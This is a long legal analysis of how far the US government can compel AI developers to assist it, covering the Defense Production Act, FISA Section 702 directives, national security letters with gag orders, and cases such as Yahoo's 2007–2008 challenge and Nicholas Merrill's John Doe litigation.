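# Compelled assistance: how far a liberal democracy can force a private AI developer to work for the state

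## What compelled assistance means, and what an AI developer could be asked for

Compelled assistance is work, access, goods or silence that a private firm must give the state under legal penalty. Democracies have long required phone companies to set up wiretaps for the police and factories to fill military orders first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defense. The government used it to allocate aluminum and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

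The phrase "compelled assistance" appears mostly in surveillance law. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) uses it for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which US agencies collect foreigners' communications through American companies. The legal scholar Ian Samuel could not find a broader term, so he coined one in *The New Writs of Assistance* (2018). His term covers everything from routine subpoenas to open-ended orders under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other lawful powers.

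Samuel had in mind companies that run networks and sell connected devices, and the state mostly wanted their knowledge. An AI developer has such knowledge too, but its product can also do the state's work, such as reading, translating, analyzing, and writing software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, would extend this to much of the work of a government's own staff.

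### Where compulsion begins

A firm that can legally refuse a request is not compelled, even if it agrees because it wants the business. Inside Privacy's *Coercive and Non-Coercive Surveillance Authorities* makes this distinction within surveillance law. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, lets agencies conduct surveillance but gives them no power to make a company help. FISA and the Wiretap Act, by contrast, require providers to supply information, facilities and technical assistance.

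Voluntary contracts and conditions of purchase therefore fall outside the definition. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold to the Pentagon under a usage policy (the contract terms that say what a customer may not do with a model), which the Pentagon at first accepted. Then, in a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Rozenshtein points out that this language conflicted with the usage policy. But under the memorandum alone, a supplier could still refuse the new terms and lose the sale.

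Regulation also carries penalties, but it binds everyone who engages in some activity, whether or not the state wants anything for its own use. *Certified Safe* (2024), for instance, argues for requiring frontier developers to get official approval. Regulation and compelled assistance can overlap. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to make companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The order regulated a class of firms, but it also compelled assistance, since the government wanted the information.

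Informal pressure is harder to classify. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 only threatened an order under the Act. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, on why that distinction may not matter: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". Such pressure gives a judge little to review, but the threatened penalty is real enough to change what a firm does.

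Seizure, finally, means that the state takes a thing and needs nothing more from its owner. The difference between seizure and a supply order is obvious for a steel mill, but much less so for model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, because an official could copy them and the developer would still have them.

Firms under compulsion often don't mind helping, so the existence of an order is little evidence of how hard a firm resisted. In *In re United States* (E.D.N.Y. 2017), a federal case in New York, agents had monitored a cooperating witness's phone for over a year, with the witness's written consent, using software that needed no help from the phone company. When that software went off the market, they asked the company to set up the tap, and it declined without a court order. The agents applied for one under the All Writs Act. The judge denied the application,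 both because the Act did not authorize the order and as a matter of discretion. A company has good reason to insist on an order even when it is willing to help. Federal law lets customers sue providers that improperly disclose their communications, and Section 702 shields a company that acts on a directive, the written government order to help with collection.

### What a developer has that a state might want

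Take an invented case. An intelligence agency has a year's worth of intercepted messages about arms smuggling, in a dozen languages, and too few analysts to read them. A private developer has a model that could get through them in a week. Its usage policy forbids surveillance work, and the model itself tends to decline when someone asks it to profile a named person. The agency could make any of these demands:

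| What the developer holds | Form of demand | What the agency would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Hand over; keep silent | Everything one suspected smuggler typed into the chatbot, with no word to him |
| Access to the model | Supply | A connection ahead of paying customers, without the surveillance clause |
| Computing capacity | Supply | A fixed share of the developer's data centers until the backlog is gone |
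| Training process | Build | A retrained version that profiles people when told to |
| Staff expertise | Supply; build | Engineers to adapt the model to smugglers' slang and keep it running |
| Weights | Hand over; surrender control | A copy of the model to run on the agency's own machines |

The demand for chat logs is the most familiar. Police in Bentonville, Arkansas, served Amazon with a warrant for whatever an Echo speaker had recorded on the night of a suspected murder in 2015. Amazon resisted, but on the eve of the hearing the suspect agreed to release the data and the company handed it over, so no court settled the matter. Samuel advises stopping companies from collecting and keeping so much in the first place, given how much legal power the government already has to demand such records. That would work for chat logs but not for weights, which a developer has to keep to have a product.

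The government usually demands secrecy along with something else. A Section 702 directive quoted by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC, 2023), which sits mostly in secret, called for "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish this acquisition", in a manner that would protect its secrecy. That one sentence covers records, the use of equipment, help and secrecy. The FBI can also issue a national security letter, which demands certain customer records without a judge's approval, and attach a gag order forbidding the company to mention it.

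The simplest tool for obtaining supply is the rated order, which a firm must fill before its other business. Agencies use it routinely, including for software, and Rozenshtein regards it as well established. Lawyers disagree about whether the government can also make a developer remove the surveillance clause. The government can argue that the model is the same product on different terms, and that the Act's allocation power lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The developer can answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that nobody can buy the unrestricted version. Rozenshtein finds neither argument conclusive, though he thinks the breadth of the allocation language tends to favor the government.

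Retraining looks much more like a demand to build something new, and the state's legal position is weaker here. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The ACLU's *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, a guide for developers, explains that an order for technical help can rest on the All Writs Act if there is a search warrant behind it, and otherwise on FISA, the Wiretap Act or the law on recording dialed numbers. It finds no clear legal duty to push malware through a firm's own software updates. An AI developer may also have a free-speech objection if decisions about training count as editorial choices, which the courts have not settled.

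Staff expertise is the only item on the list that is hard to extract from unwilling people. A firm's best engineers can resign even while the firm is under an order to perform. The Defense Production Act itself provides for bringing in experts through a pool of industry executives who volunteer for government service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

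*Certified Safe* describes a model's weights as essentially a single computer file, and says that having them is functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself. An agency with the file and enough chips would no longer need the developer's permission for each use, and no usage policy would stop it in practice. The Defense Production Act may not let the government demand the file. The president must find that a material is scarce and critical before using the act's main powers, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that weights fail this test because anyone holding them can copy them at will. Advanced chips might pass. The argument seems right about the file, but it offers less protection against demands for access to a running model, which the government could call a service and which uses scarce chips.

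The state could go beyond taking a copy and take control of the developer itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a hypothetical system that could do five to ten years of military research in one year, and mentions nationalization as a possible response. It also describes a scenario in which AI outperforms people at surveillance and intelligence analysis, a much larger version of the invented agency's backlog.

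### What can hold the state back

Three things might limit such demands: statutes, courts and public contest. They work differently for each power, and six questions bring out the differences.

1. Who authorizes the demand?
2. What standard must the government meet?
3. Who can challenge it?
4. Does review come before the firm complies, or after?
5. Does the public learn of it?
6. What does refusal cost?

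Statutes set who can compel assistance and what standard they must meet, and both vary widely. Under the Defense Production Act, the president acts when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to the national defense, subject to the finding about scarcity. An ordinary FISA wiretap requires a judge to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 falls between them. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify a set of procedures, the FISC approves the procedures for up to a year, and nobody outside the executive approves individual targets.

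Congress wrote all of these laws before anyone was selling frontier AI. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reviewed the law as of 2024, including export rules, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal money, and concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* agrees that an agency could restrict the release of models only with an explicit grant from Congress. The reason is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization for powers of vast economic or political weight. But both works are about *restricting* AI. A government that wants a developer's help can point to statutes that expressly mention compulsion, and the doctrine protects the firm less against those.

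Some powers expire, but orders already issued under them can stay in force. Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, yet existing directives remain binding until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The FISC had reportedly approved another year of collection that March. In November, Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported that the law was still lapsed, that collection could run until March 2027, and that the administration was pressing for renewal before a new Congress could add limits. The Defense Production Act also has a sunset clause, which Congress moved from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In a lapse, agencies cannot issue new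 rated contracts but existing ones continue, and Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says agencies could arguably place new orders under some of those. At least one department was planning to have the power after September, since the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule due for publication on December 4, sets out how it will issue rated and allocation orders.

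**Courts** matter only if somebody can bring a case. A company that receives a Section 702 directive can challenge it before the FISC, and the opinion that quotes the directive's wording concerned such a challenge, which the court found serious enough for full review. The foreigner whose messages the agency wants normally won't know there is anything to challenge. A judge who hears a case may also defer to the executive, giving weight to its judgment because the subject is national security, and this can decide a close case.

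Timing can matter as much as the merits. The Defense Production Act carries criminal penalties, so a developer that thinks an order is unlawful would probably comply under protest and immediately ask for a *temporary restraining order*, an emergency halt that a court can sometimes grant within days. An *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it, takes longer. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction while the case is still running if, broadly, the firm looks likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair later. A *stay* suspends a ruling or order while a court considers it further, so a firm can win an injunction and lose its benefit a week later if an appeals court stays it. *Summary judgment* is a decision without trial, available when the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter and disagree only about the law. Three judges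 normally hear a federal appeal. The loser can ask for *rehearing en banc*, by the full court, but the court rarely agrees.

These remedies suit some demands better than others. If a court blocks an order for priority access, the developer cuts the connection and is roughly where it started. If the agency already has a copy of the weights, a judge can order it to delete them, but the developer has to trust that every copy in a classified facility is gone. Protection for weights therefore depends almost entirely on whether a court reviews the order before the developer hands them over.

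**Public contest** covers what happens outside court: press coverage, pressure from legislators and customers, protest by employees, and other firms joining in or staying away. It can happen only if someone outside learns of the demand. In the New York wiretap case, the application itself was sealed for 90 days, and the government could ask to renew the seal. FISC orders are classified when issued. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the administration to publish the March 2026 order within 15 days. Nearly two months after their letter went into the Congressional Record, the order did not seem to have been published. By contrast, the press reported the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic within a day.

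Even when a demand is public, resisting it falls mostly to the company. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review survey, observes that technology firms came to stand between the state and its citizens because they were everywhere, without anyone planning it. They also have shareholders and a good deal to lose. A provider that disobeys a FISC order to comply risks being held in contempt of court, which is usually punished with fines. A developer that refuses a government customer may also lose business, particularly if its competitors have already accepted the terms.

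## Handing over communications: directives under FISA Section 702

A single directive under Section 702 can last a year and cover many of a company's foreign customers, and no judge approves the directive itself. A developer whose chatbot has users abroad holds conversations that intelligence agencies might want.

### From certification to directive

The process starts with a certification by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the text of Section 702 before the June 2026 lapse, requires them to attest to the FISC, under oath and under seal, that they have procedures for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and for searching what the agencies have collected. Foreign intelligence must be a significant purpose of the collection. The agencies must reasonably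 believe that each target is abroad and may not intentionally target an American anywhere. The certification doesn't have to name any target or say where the collection will happen.

The FISC has 30 days to check that the certification is complete and that the procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. If the court finds a fault, the government must either fix it within 30 days or stop collecting, though collection may continue during an appeal. In an emergency, the officials can start collecting first and file their certification within seven days.

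The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the provider a directive for the "information, facilities, or assistance" they need. The provider must help immediately and disturb the target's service as little as possible. The government pays the provider the going rate, and the statute protects the provider from lawsuits for complying.

A provider that objects can petition the FISC to change the directive or set it aside. The court must assign a judge within 24 hours. The judge has five days to reject a frivolous petition and 30 days to decide any other, though the court can extend both limits for good cause. The provider wins only if the directive breaks the statute's requirements or is otherwise unlawful. Showing that it is merely burdensome or unwise is not enough. The directive stays in force while the judge considers the petition.

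Alternatively, the provider can refuse and wait. The attorney general must then ask the FISC for an order to compel, and the contempt penalty applies to defying that order, not the directive. On paper, then, the provider faces no penalty until a judge has ruled, which is a better position than a firm has under the Defense Production Act, where refusal can be a crime. Either side can appeal to the Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. But all petitions are under seal, and if the government asks, the judge must read its submissions without showing them to the provider.

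### Yahoo's refusal

Yahoo is the only company whose fight over such directives is public in any detail. It fought them under the Protect America Act, the predecessor of Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces that law to the Bush administration's collection of communications outside FISA after the September 11 attacks. When the collection became public in 2005, the administration sought the FISC's approval for it. The court approved a program-wide arrangement in January 2007, but in May it insisted on deciding for itself whether each target had terrorist ties. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Act, which let officials authorize the collection themselves and was due to expire in 180 days.

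Yahoo received directives that year and refused to comply. ODNI's *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* lists the filings in the case. On November 21, 2007, the government asked the FISC to compel Yahoo. After five months of briefs and sworn declarations, during which the Act expired, the court held the directives lawful on April 25, 2008, and ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime. The court refused on May 9, and the government moved the same day to have Yahoo held in civil contempt. Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, later wrote that the government had threatened a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo filed a compliance report on May 14.

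By the time the Court of Review heard the appeal, Yahoo was already helping with the surveillance it said was unconstitutional. Its refusal had delayed the government for nearly six months after the motion to compel.

Selya (2008) wrote *In re Directives* for a three-judge appeal panel, which ruled for Yahoo only on whether it could bring the case. Litigants normally can't sue over other people's rights, but the Act let a provider challenge a directive's legality, and Selya read this as allowing challenges based on the rights of the provider's customers. Without that reading, hardly anyone could have raised those rights.

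Yahoo lost on everything else. It argued that the government needed warrants, but Selya relied on Supreme Court cases that excuse the government from getting one when it has "special needs" beyond ordinary policing, such as testing railroad workers for drugs. He reasoned that foreign intelligence was such a need and that warrants would probably slow the collection of information that goes stale quickly. Surveillance without a warrant still had to be reasonable, so the court weighed national security against the safeguards for privacy, and it upheld the directives.

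In his ruling, Selya deferred to the government, accepting its stated purpose on the presumption that officials do their duty properly. Some of the safeguards were in classified procedures that Yahoo never saw. Yahoo had limited its argument to possible harm to Americans, so the decision offers little help to a company that wants to protect foreign users.

Yahoo did not ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. The court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 with the company's name blacked out. Yahoo (2013) asked the FISC to release the order and the briefs after the government agreed that the company's name was no longer secret. ODNI released most of the papers in September 2014, nearly seven years after the government went to court.

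The public record shows only two challenges by providers to Section 702 directives. One company, still unnamed, lost before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2014, and another won in 2022. Other challenges may be under seal. Providers have little reason to fight a directive, because the government pays them for complying, they can't be sued for it, and their customers may not learn of a challenge for years.

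### Who counts as a provider

The company that won in 2022 argued that it was not an "electronic communication service provider", the only kind of firm to which the officials can address a directive. The FISC agreed about the service in question, and the Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023. The published opinions are redacted to hide what the company does, but the New York Times later reported that it ran a data center for cloud computing.

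At that time the definition covered phone and internet carriers, services that let people send and receive messages, services that store or process data for the public, and any other *communication* service provider with access to communications in transit or in storage. A firm that houses other companies' servers may have physical access to the machines without handling anyone's messages.

Congress closed this gap in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which also extended Section 702 for two years. The new clause, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempts firms that serve primarily as hotels or other public accommodations, dwellings, community facilities or places to eat. Congress would not have needed to exempt restaurants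 unless the clause could otherwise reach them.

Goitein (2026), a longtime critic of the program at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified to Congress that RISAA lets the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. This seems to be a correct reading of the text. An office landlord or a contractor who services routers has access to communications equipment, and neither falls under the exemptions for businesses such as hotels and restaurants. In April 2024 the Justice Department told senators that it would apply the clause only to the type of provider at issue in the litigation. But a later attorney general could drop that promise, and a judge asked to enforce a directive would start from the statute's words.

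The episode also shows that a court victory can be short-lived, because Congress rewrote the definition the year after the company won in two secret courts.

### The lapse in 2026

RISAA set Section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress moved the date to June 12 and then could not agree on anything further. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until April 2029, but on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter on Congress, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The changes the newsletter lists concern FBI searches for Americans' information. The bill would require monthly reviews and approval by FBI attorneys instead of supervisors, and set criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules.

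The House then rejected even a three-week extension, 198 to 218. According to Locke Step's opinion newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, House Democrats were withholding their votes until President Trump withdrew Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence, and 19 Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants for searches. Neither objection concerned which companies the government can compel.

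Congress therefore never narrowed the definition. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would have narrowed it and required warrants, but it did not become law. Instead, the automatic repeal removed all of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702 and the definition of a provider. A June 2026 Congressional Research Service note explains that, under the directives that remain in force, providers keep their protection from lawsuits and their right to petition, and the FISC can still compel them and hold them in contempt. The note cites a precedent from Yahoo's case, in which the FISC held that directives under the Protect America Act survived even though the Act had expired before the court ruled.

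The lapse made little practical difference at first. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) described lawmakers in mid-July as in no rush to fix it. The new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the number of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a quick renewal, so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply. McDaniel's NPR report *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) found that people on all sides expected such refusals to fail in court, though some lawmakers feared that a company might stop helping while a case dragged on.

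It is less clear whether the government can serve a *new* directive on a company that had none in June. The transition rules preserve any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued. The government could argue that the authorization survives, along with the power to issue directives under it. The company could answer that the rules preserve existing directives but don't cover new ones. Yahoo's case doesn't settle the point, because its directives were issued before the lapse. Until Congress acts, the company's argument may be the best one available to an AI developer that has never received a directive.

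The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. The attorney general, Clayton and the director of the CIA asked Congress to act by December 9, 2026. Senator Warner thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill, while Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubts it can pass this year at all. Renewal would most likely be attached to the annual defense bill, whose final text was still under negotiation in mid-November. The law was still lapsed at the start of December 2026.

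If Congress passes nothing, the government will generally need an ordinary FISA order, based on probable cause, for each target. In June two Republican committee chairs, Senators Cotton and Chuck Grassley, suggested preparing an executive order to fill the gap, but such an order, like Executive Order 12333, could not make a company help. The government might also try to use a clause in the old text that keeps directives in effect while the FISC considers a new certification. The Congressional Research Service, however, reads the law to mean that the power ends when the court's authorization expires.

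### What happens to the messages afterwards

ODNI estimates that the Section 702 program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community. House Intelligence Committee Democrats describe the targets as foreigners who possess foreign intelligence, including spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. When a target and an American write to each other, the agencies get the American's messages too, and the FBI can later search for them by name or email address without a warrant.

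FBI staff ran more than 278,000 of these searches improperly between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and donors to a congressional campaign. The FISC called the violations "persistent and widespread". By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI called the 2025 increase slight, though it was about a third.

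These counts may also be incomplete. In March 2026 the FISC objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, carrying a WIRED story, reports that the court renewed the program anyway. The government's own deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed on September 13, but the ruling stayed secret. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the court found the bureau's searches more than 99 percent compliant. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, replies that an audit can't catch searches that nobody logged as searches. That objection to the percentage is fair, but outsiders can't tell how many such searches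 there were without seeing the ruling.

The government's case for the program rests on how much it uses the results. It says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, and in November the three officials warned that delay would put lives at risk, including those of troops abroad. The 60 percent figure is hard to check, but it suggests that losing the program entirely would hurt. It is much weaker evidence against requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages, since the government would still collect the foreign messages.

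*Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it lawfully holds, just as the FBI doesn't need one to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. It adds that the FISC has four times declined to treat an FBI search as a separate Fourth Amendment event. But Locke Step notes that a federal appeals court held in 2019 that such a search is a separate event, and that a judge in Brooklyn later found some of the searches unconstitutional but let the evidence stand.

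Once a provider has handed messages over, it can't control what happens to them or attach a usage policy to them. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that in November more than two dozen civil society groups wrote to congressional leaders that AI tools are making it cheaper and easier to compile and analyze Americans' data at scale. The groups were writing about what agencies do with data they already have. A chatbot developer's customers could have their chats in the database, and agencies could use that developer's model, or a rival's, to analyze them.

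### One foreign user and a hosted chatbot

Suppose one of the invented arms smugglers is a freight broker in Mombasa. He uses a chatbot, hosted by an American developer on its own servers, to translate messages from suppliers, draft customs forms and work out shipping routes. He is Kenyan and has never been to the United States. An agency decides that he has foreign intelligence, identifies his account by its email address, and wants his conversations with the chatbot.

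No court has publicly ruled on whether the developer of a hosted chatbot is a covered provider, so what follows is inference from the statute. The developer fits most easily into the category of services that store or process data for the public, because the broker sends text to someone else's computer, which processes it, keeps a copy and sends back a result. The developer could argue that the broker is only using a product, and that typing to a machine is not communicating with anyone. That argument is weaker if the chatbot also sends the broker's emails or lets him share a conversation with a partner. Since 2024, the developer may also be covered by the equipment clause, which requires only a service provider with access to machines that may carry or store communications. A developer's servers plainly qualify, unless a judge accepts that chats with a model are not communications and that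 the servers carry nothing else. The 2022 ruling shows that arguments over definitions can win, but Congress has since broadened the definition, which leaves much less room for them.

If the developer rents its computing from a cloud company, the agency might not need the developer, because the cloud company also stores data for the public and could receive the directive instead. Whether it could provide readable chats would depend on who holds the encryption keys. The secrecy requirement would keep the cloud company from warning the developer.

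If the developer is covered, the directive would reach the broker's stored chats, the files he uploaded, his account details and probably the model's replies, since they are messages to him. It would probably reach new conversations too. A developer that deletes chats after a month could not produce last year's, but the agency could ask it to copy each new one as it arrives. Encryption offers less protection here than it does for private messaging, because a hosted model normally has to process the broker's words in readable form to answer them. The messaging service Signal, answering a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, could provide only an account's creation time and last connection date.

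Other users' conversations are better protected. RISAA permanently bars the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target, such as a stranger's chat about the broker. An order to scan every user's chats for signs of smuggling would also be hard to justify under a law about targeting particular people. But if the broker shares a conversation with a customer in Houston, the agencies get her part too, and the FBI may later search for her by name.

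Section 702 gives the government a weaker claim to the model weights. A directive can require only the help "necessary to accomplish the acquisition", and the acquisition consists of foreign intelligence from or about the people targeted. The agency can copy the broker's chats without having the model that answered them. The government could argue that the model falls under "facilities", but it would still have to explain why the collection depends on having it. Its best case might be a developer that trains on its users' conversations, so that the weights contain traces of the broker's chats. Even then, the chats themselves would be a far better source, and collecting weights that also reflect millions of other people's text would fit poorly with targeting one man. The statute also doesn't clearly let the agency make the developer use its model to read the agency's backlog of intercepts,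 because that work comes after the acquisition.

Retraining is a somewhat closer call. Suppose the agency wants a version of the chatbot that steers the broker toward naming his suppliers. The government could argue that retraining is "assistance", a word the statute doesn't define, and that the information would not exist without it. The developer has two good replies. The statute covers acquiring information, and a chatbot that coaxes new admissions out of a user is interrogating him. The assistance must also produce "a minimum of interference" with the service the target receives, and retraining would change that service on purpose. The government might respond that a change the broker never notices hardly interferes with anything. The developer's reading seems stronger, but the statute surely covers some technical work, since someone has to build the connection that copies the chats,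 and no published ruling sets a limit on that work.

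## Keeping silent: national security letters and their gag orders

A national security letter (NSL), unlike a Section 702 directive, can target an American, and the FBI can send one without a judge's approval. The company that receives it usually may not tell the customer, the press or a member of Congress. An NSL covers much less than a directive does, since the FBI can use it to demand records about a customer but not the customer's messages.

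### What a letter can demand

Four statutes authorize five kinds of national security letter. The kind that matters most to technology firms comes from Section 2709 of the federal criminal code, which dates from 1986. That section, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, requires "a wire or electronic communication service provider" to hand over subscriber information, toll billing records (lists of calls made and received) and "electronic communication transactional records", a phrase it doesn't define. The other three statutes cover bank records, the names of a person's banks and employers, full credit reports in terrorism cases, and the finances of government employees suspected of leaking secrets.

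The FBI director, a headquarters official of at least deputy assistant director rank, or the agent in charge of a field office can sign a national security letter. The signer certifies that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or spying, and that any investigation of an American isn't based solely on activity the First Amendment protects. Until the Patriot Act of 2001, the records also had to pertain to a foreign power or its agent. Since then the FBI has been able to request the records of people it doesn't suspect of anything, such as a suspect's landlord or a cousin he phones.

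The FBI cannot use a national security letter to get the content of messages, because the law has long protected content more strongly than records. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the phone numbers people dial, since callers knowingly give them to the phone company. It had already held that the conversation itself is protected. Congress could therefore let the FBI collect records without a court's approval, but agents generally need that approval to read an email.

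Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*, a company can ask a federal court to set a letter aside as "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". If it ignores the letter, the attorney general can ask a court to order compliance, and defying that order is contempt. As with Section 702, the company faces no penalty for refusing until a judge has ruled.

Talking about a letter is riskier, because knowingly breaking the gag with intent to obstruct an investigation is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. To impose a gag, an FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomatic relations. The company may then tell only its lawyers, the staff it needs in order to comply, and anyone else the FBI allows.

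### The gag in court

In early 2004 the FBI sent a national security letter to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York. The law then gave him no way to challenge the letter, and the gag order had no end date and didn't clearly let him call a lawyer. He called one anyway, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for him under the name John Doe. In *Doe v. Ashcroft* (2004), Judge Victor Marrero struck the statute down because in practice it kept recipients out of court and because its permanent, automatic gag violated the First Amendment.

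Congress amended the law in 2006, while the case was on appeal. Recipients could now consult a lawyer and go to court, but a judge had to accept a senior official's certification of harm as conclusive unless it was made in bad faith. Marrero struck down the new version too.

In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (Newman, 2008), an appeals court repaired the law by setting three conditions, which the Congressional Research Service (2014) lists. The FBI must tell recipients that they may object to the gag. If a recipient objects, the government must promptly go to court and bear the burden of justifying the gag. The judge may not treat the government's word as conclusive. Lawyers call this arrangement *reciprocal notice*. It helps small companies because they can start a court case by sending a letter, which obliges the government to sue.

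Under the improved procedure, Marrero upheld the gag after a closed hearing at which only the government appeared, although he ordered it to give Merrill an unclassified summary of its evidence. By then the FBI had long since dropped its demand for the records. A settlement in 2010 let Merrill say that he was John Doe, and in 2015 Marrero lifted the rest of the gag, finding that the government no longer had a good reason for it. After more than 11 years of silence, Merrill could publish what the FBI had asked for in 2004: login records, screen names, billing, merchandise orders from the previous 180 days, and anything else he considered a transactional record.

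Susan Illston, a judge in California, went further than the appeals court in New York. In March 2013 she held that the amended gag rules were unconstitutional, that the rest of Section 2709 could not survive without them, and that the FBI must stop issuing letters under it. She suspended her order so that the government could appeal, so the FBI never had to stop issuing letters.

Congress changed the law again before that appeal was decided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*, the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, barred bulk collection, let recipients publish how often they receive letters, within limits, and changed how gags are reviewed. It left out a proposal to require a judge's approval before a letter goes out. The Act wrote reciprocal notice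 into the statute, giving the government 30 days to go to court after a recipient objects. It also required the attorney general to adopt rules for reviewing old gags, under which the FBI reconsiders a gag three years after it opens a full investigation and again when it closes the investigation.

In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the amended law against challenges from two companies, the phone carrier CREDO Mobile and the internet firm Cloudflare. The judges accepted that the gag restricts speech because of its content, and courts usually strike down laws that do this. But they found the interest in secrecy compelling and the restriction narrow enough, since officials must justify each gag individually and a judge can shorten or lift it. These safeguards are probably the law's best defense, but their weak point is that a judge normally reviews a gag only if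 the company objects.

Twitter had meanwhile tried to publish the exact number of letters and FISA orders it received in the second half of 2013, but the FBI refused to allow it. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the same appeals court sided with the government after reading classified evidence that exact figures would help foreign adversaries work out which services are under surveillance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 2709* counts 36 court decisions applying the section, the most recent being *Twitter v. Garland*.

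### What the auditors found in 2007

When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it ordered an audit of the letters. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) covered 2003 to 2005. The FBI made 143,074 requests in those three years, compared with about 8,500 in 2000. A single letter can contain many requests, and in one investigation nine letters asked about 11,100 phone numbers.

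The FBI's count of national security letters was large but still too low. In four field offices, auditors found 17 percent more letters in the case files than in the FBI's database. Nearly 4,600 requests were also never reported to Congress because staff had entered them late.

FBI offices had reported 26 possible violations to headquarters in three years. The auditors read only 77 case files and found another 22 that had gone unreported. Most were mistakes, such as mistyped phone numbers or companies that sent too much, and the auditors found no deliberate lawbreaking in either group. But some were serious. Agents obtained full credit reports in spying cases, though the law allows them only for terrorism. One letter demanded housing and campus health records from a university in North Carolina, which refused, and the FBI followed up with a grand jury subpoena.

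The worst finding concerned requests that weren't NSLs. Between March 2003 and December 2005, an FBI counterterrorism unit sent three phone companies at least 739 "exigent letters" about roughly 3,000 numbers. The letters claimed an emergency and stated that subpoenas were already with prosecutors. The companies, which had contracts with the FBI, handed over the records. The auditors checked 25 of the letters and couldn't confirm any of the subpoenas. Nobody who signed the letters had authority to sign an NSL. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and spent nearly two years advising the unit to fix it.

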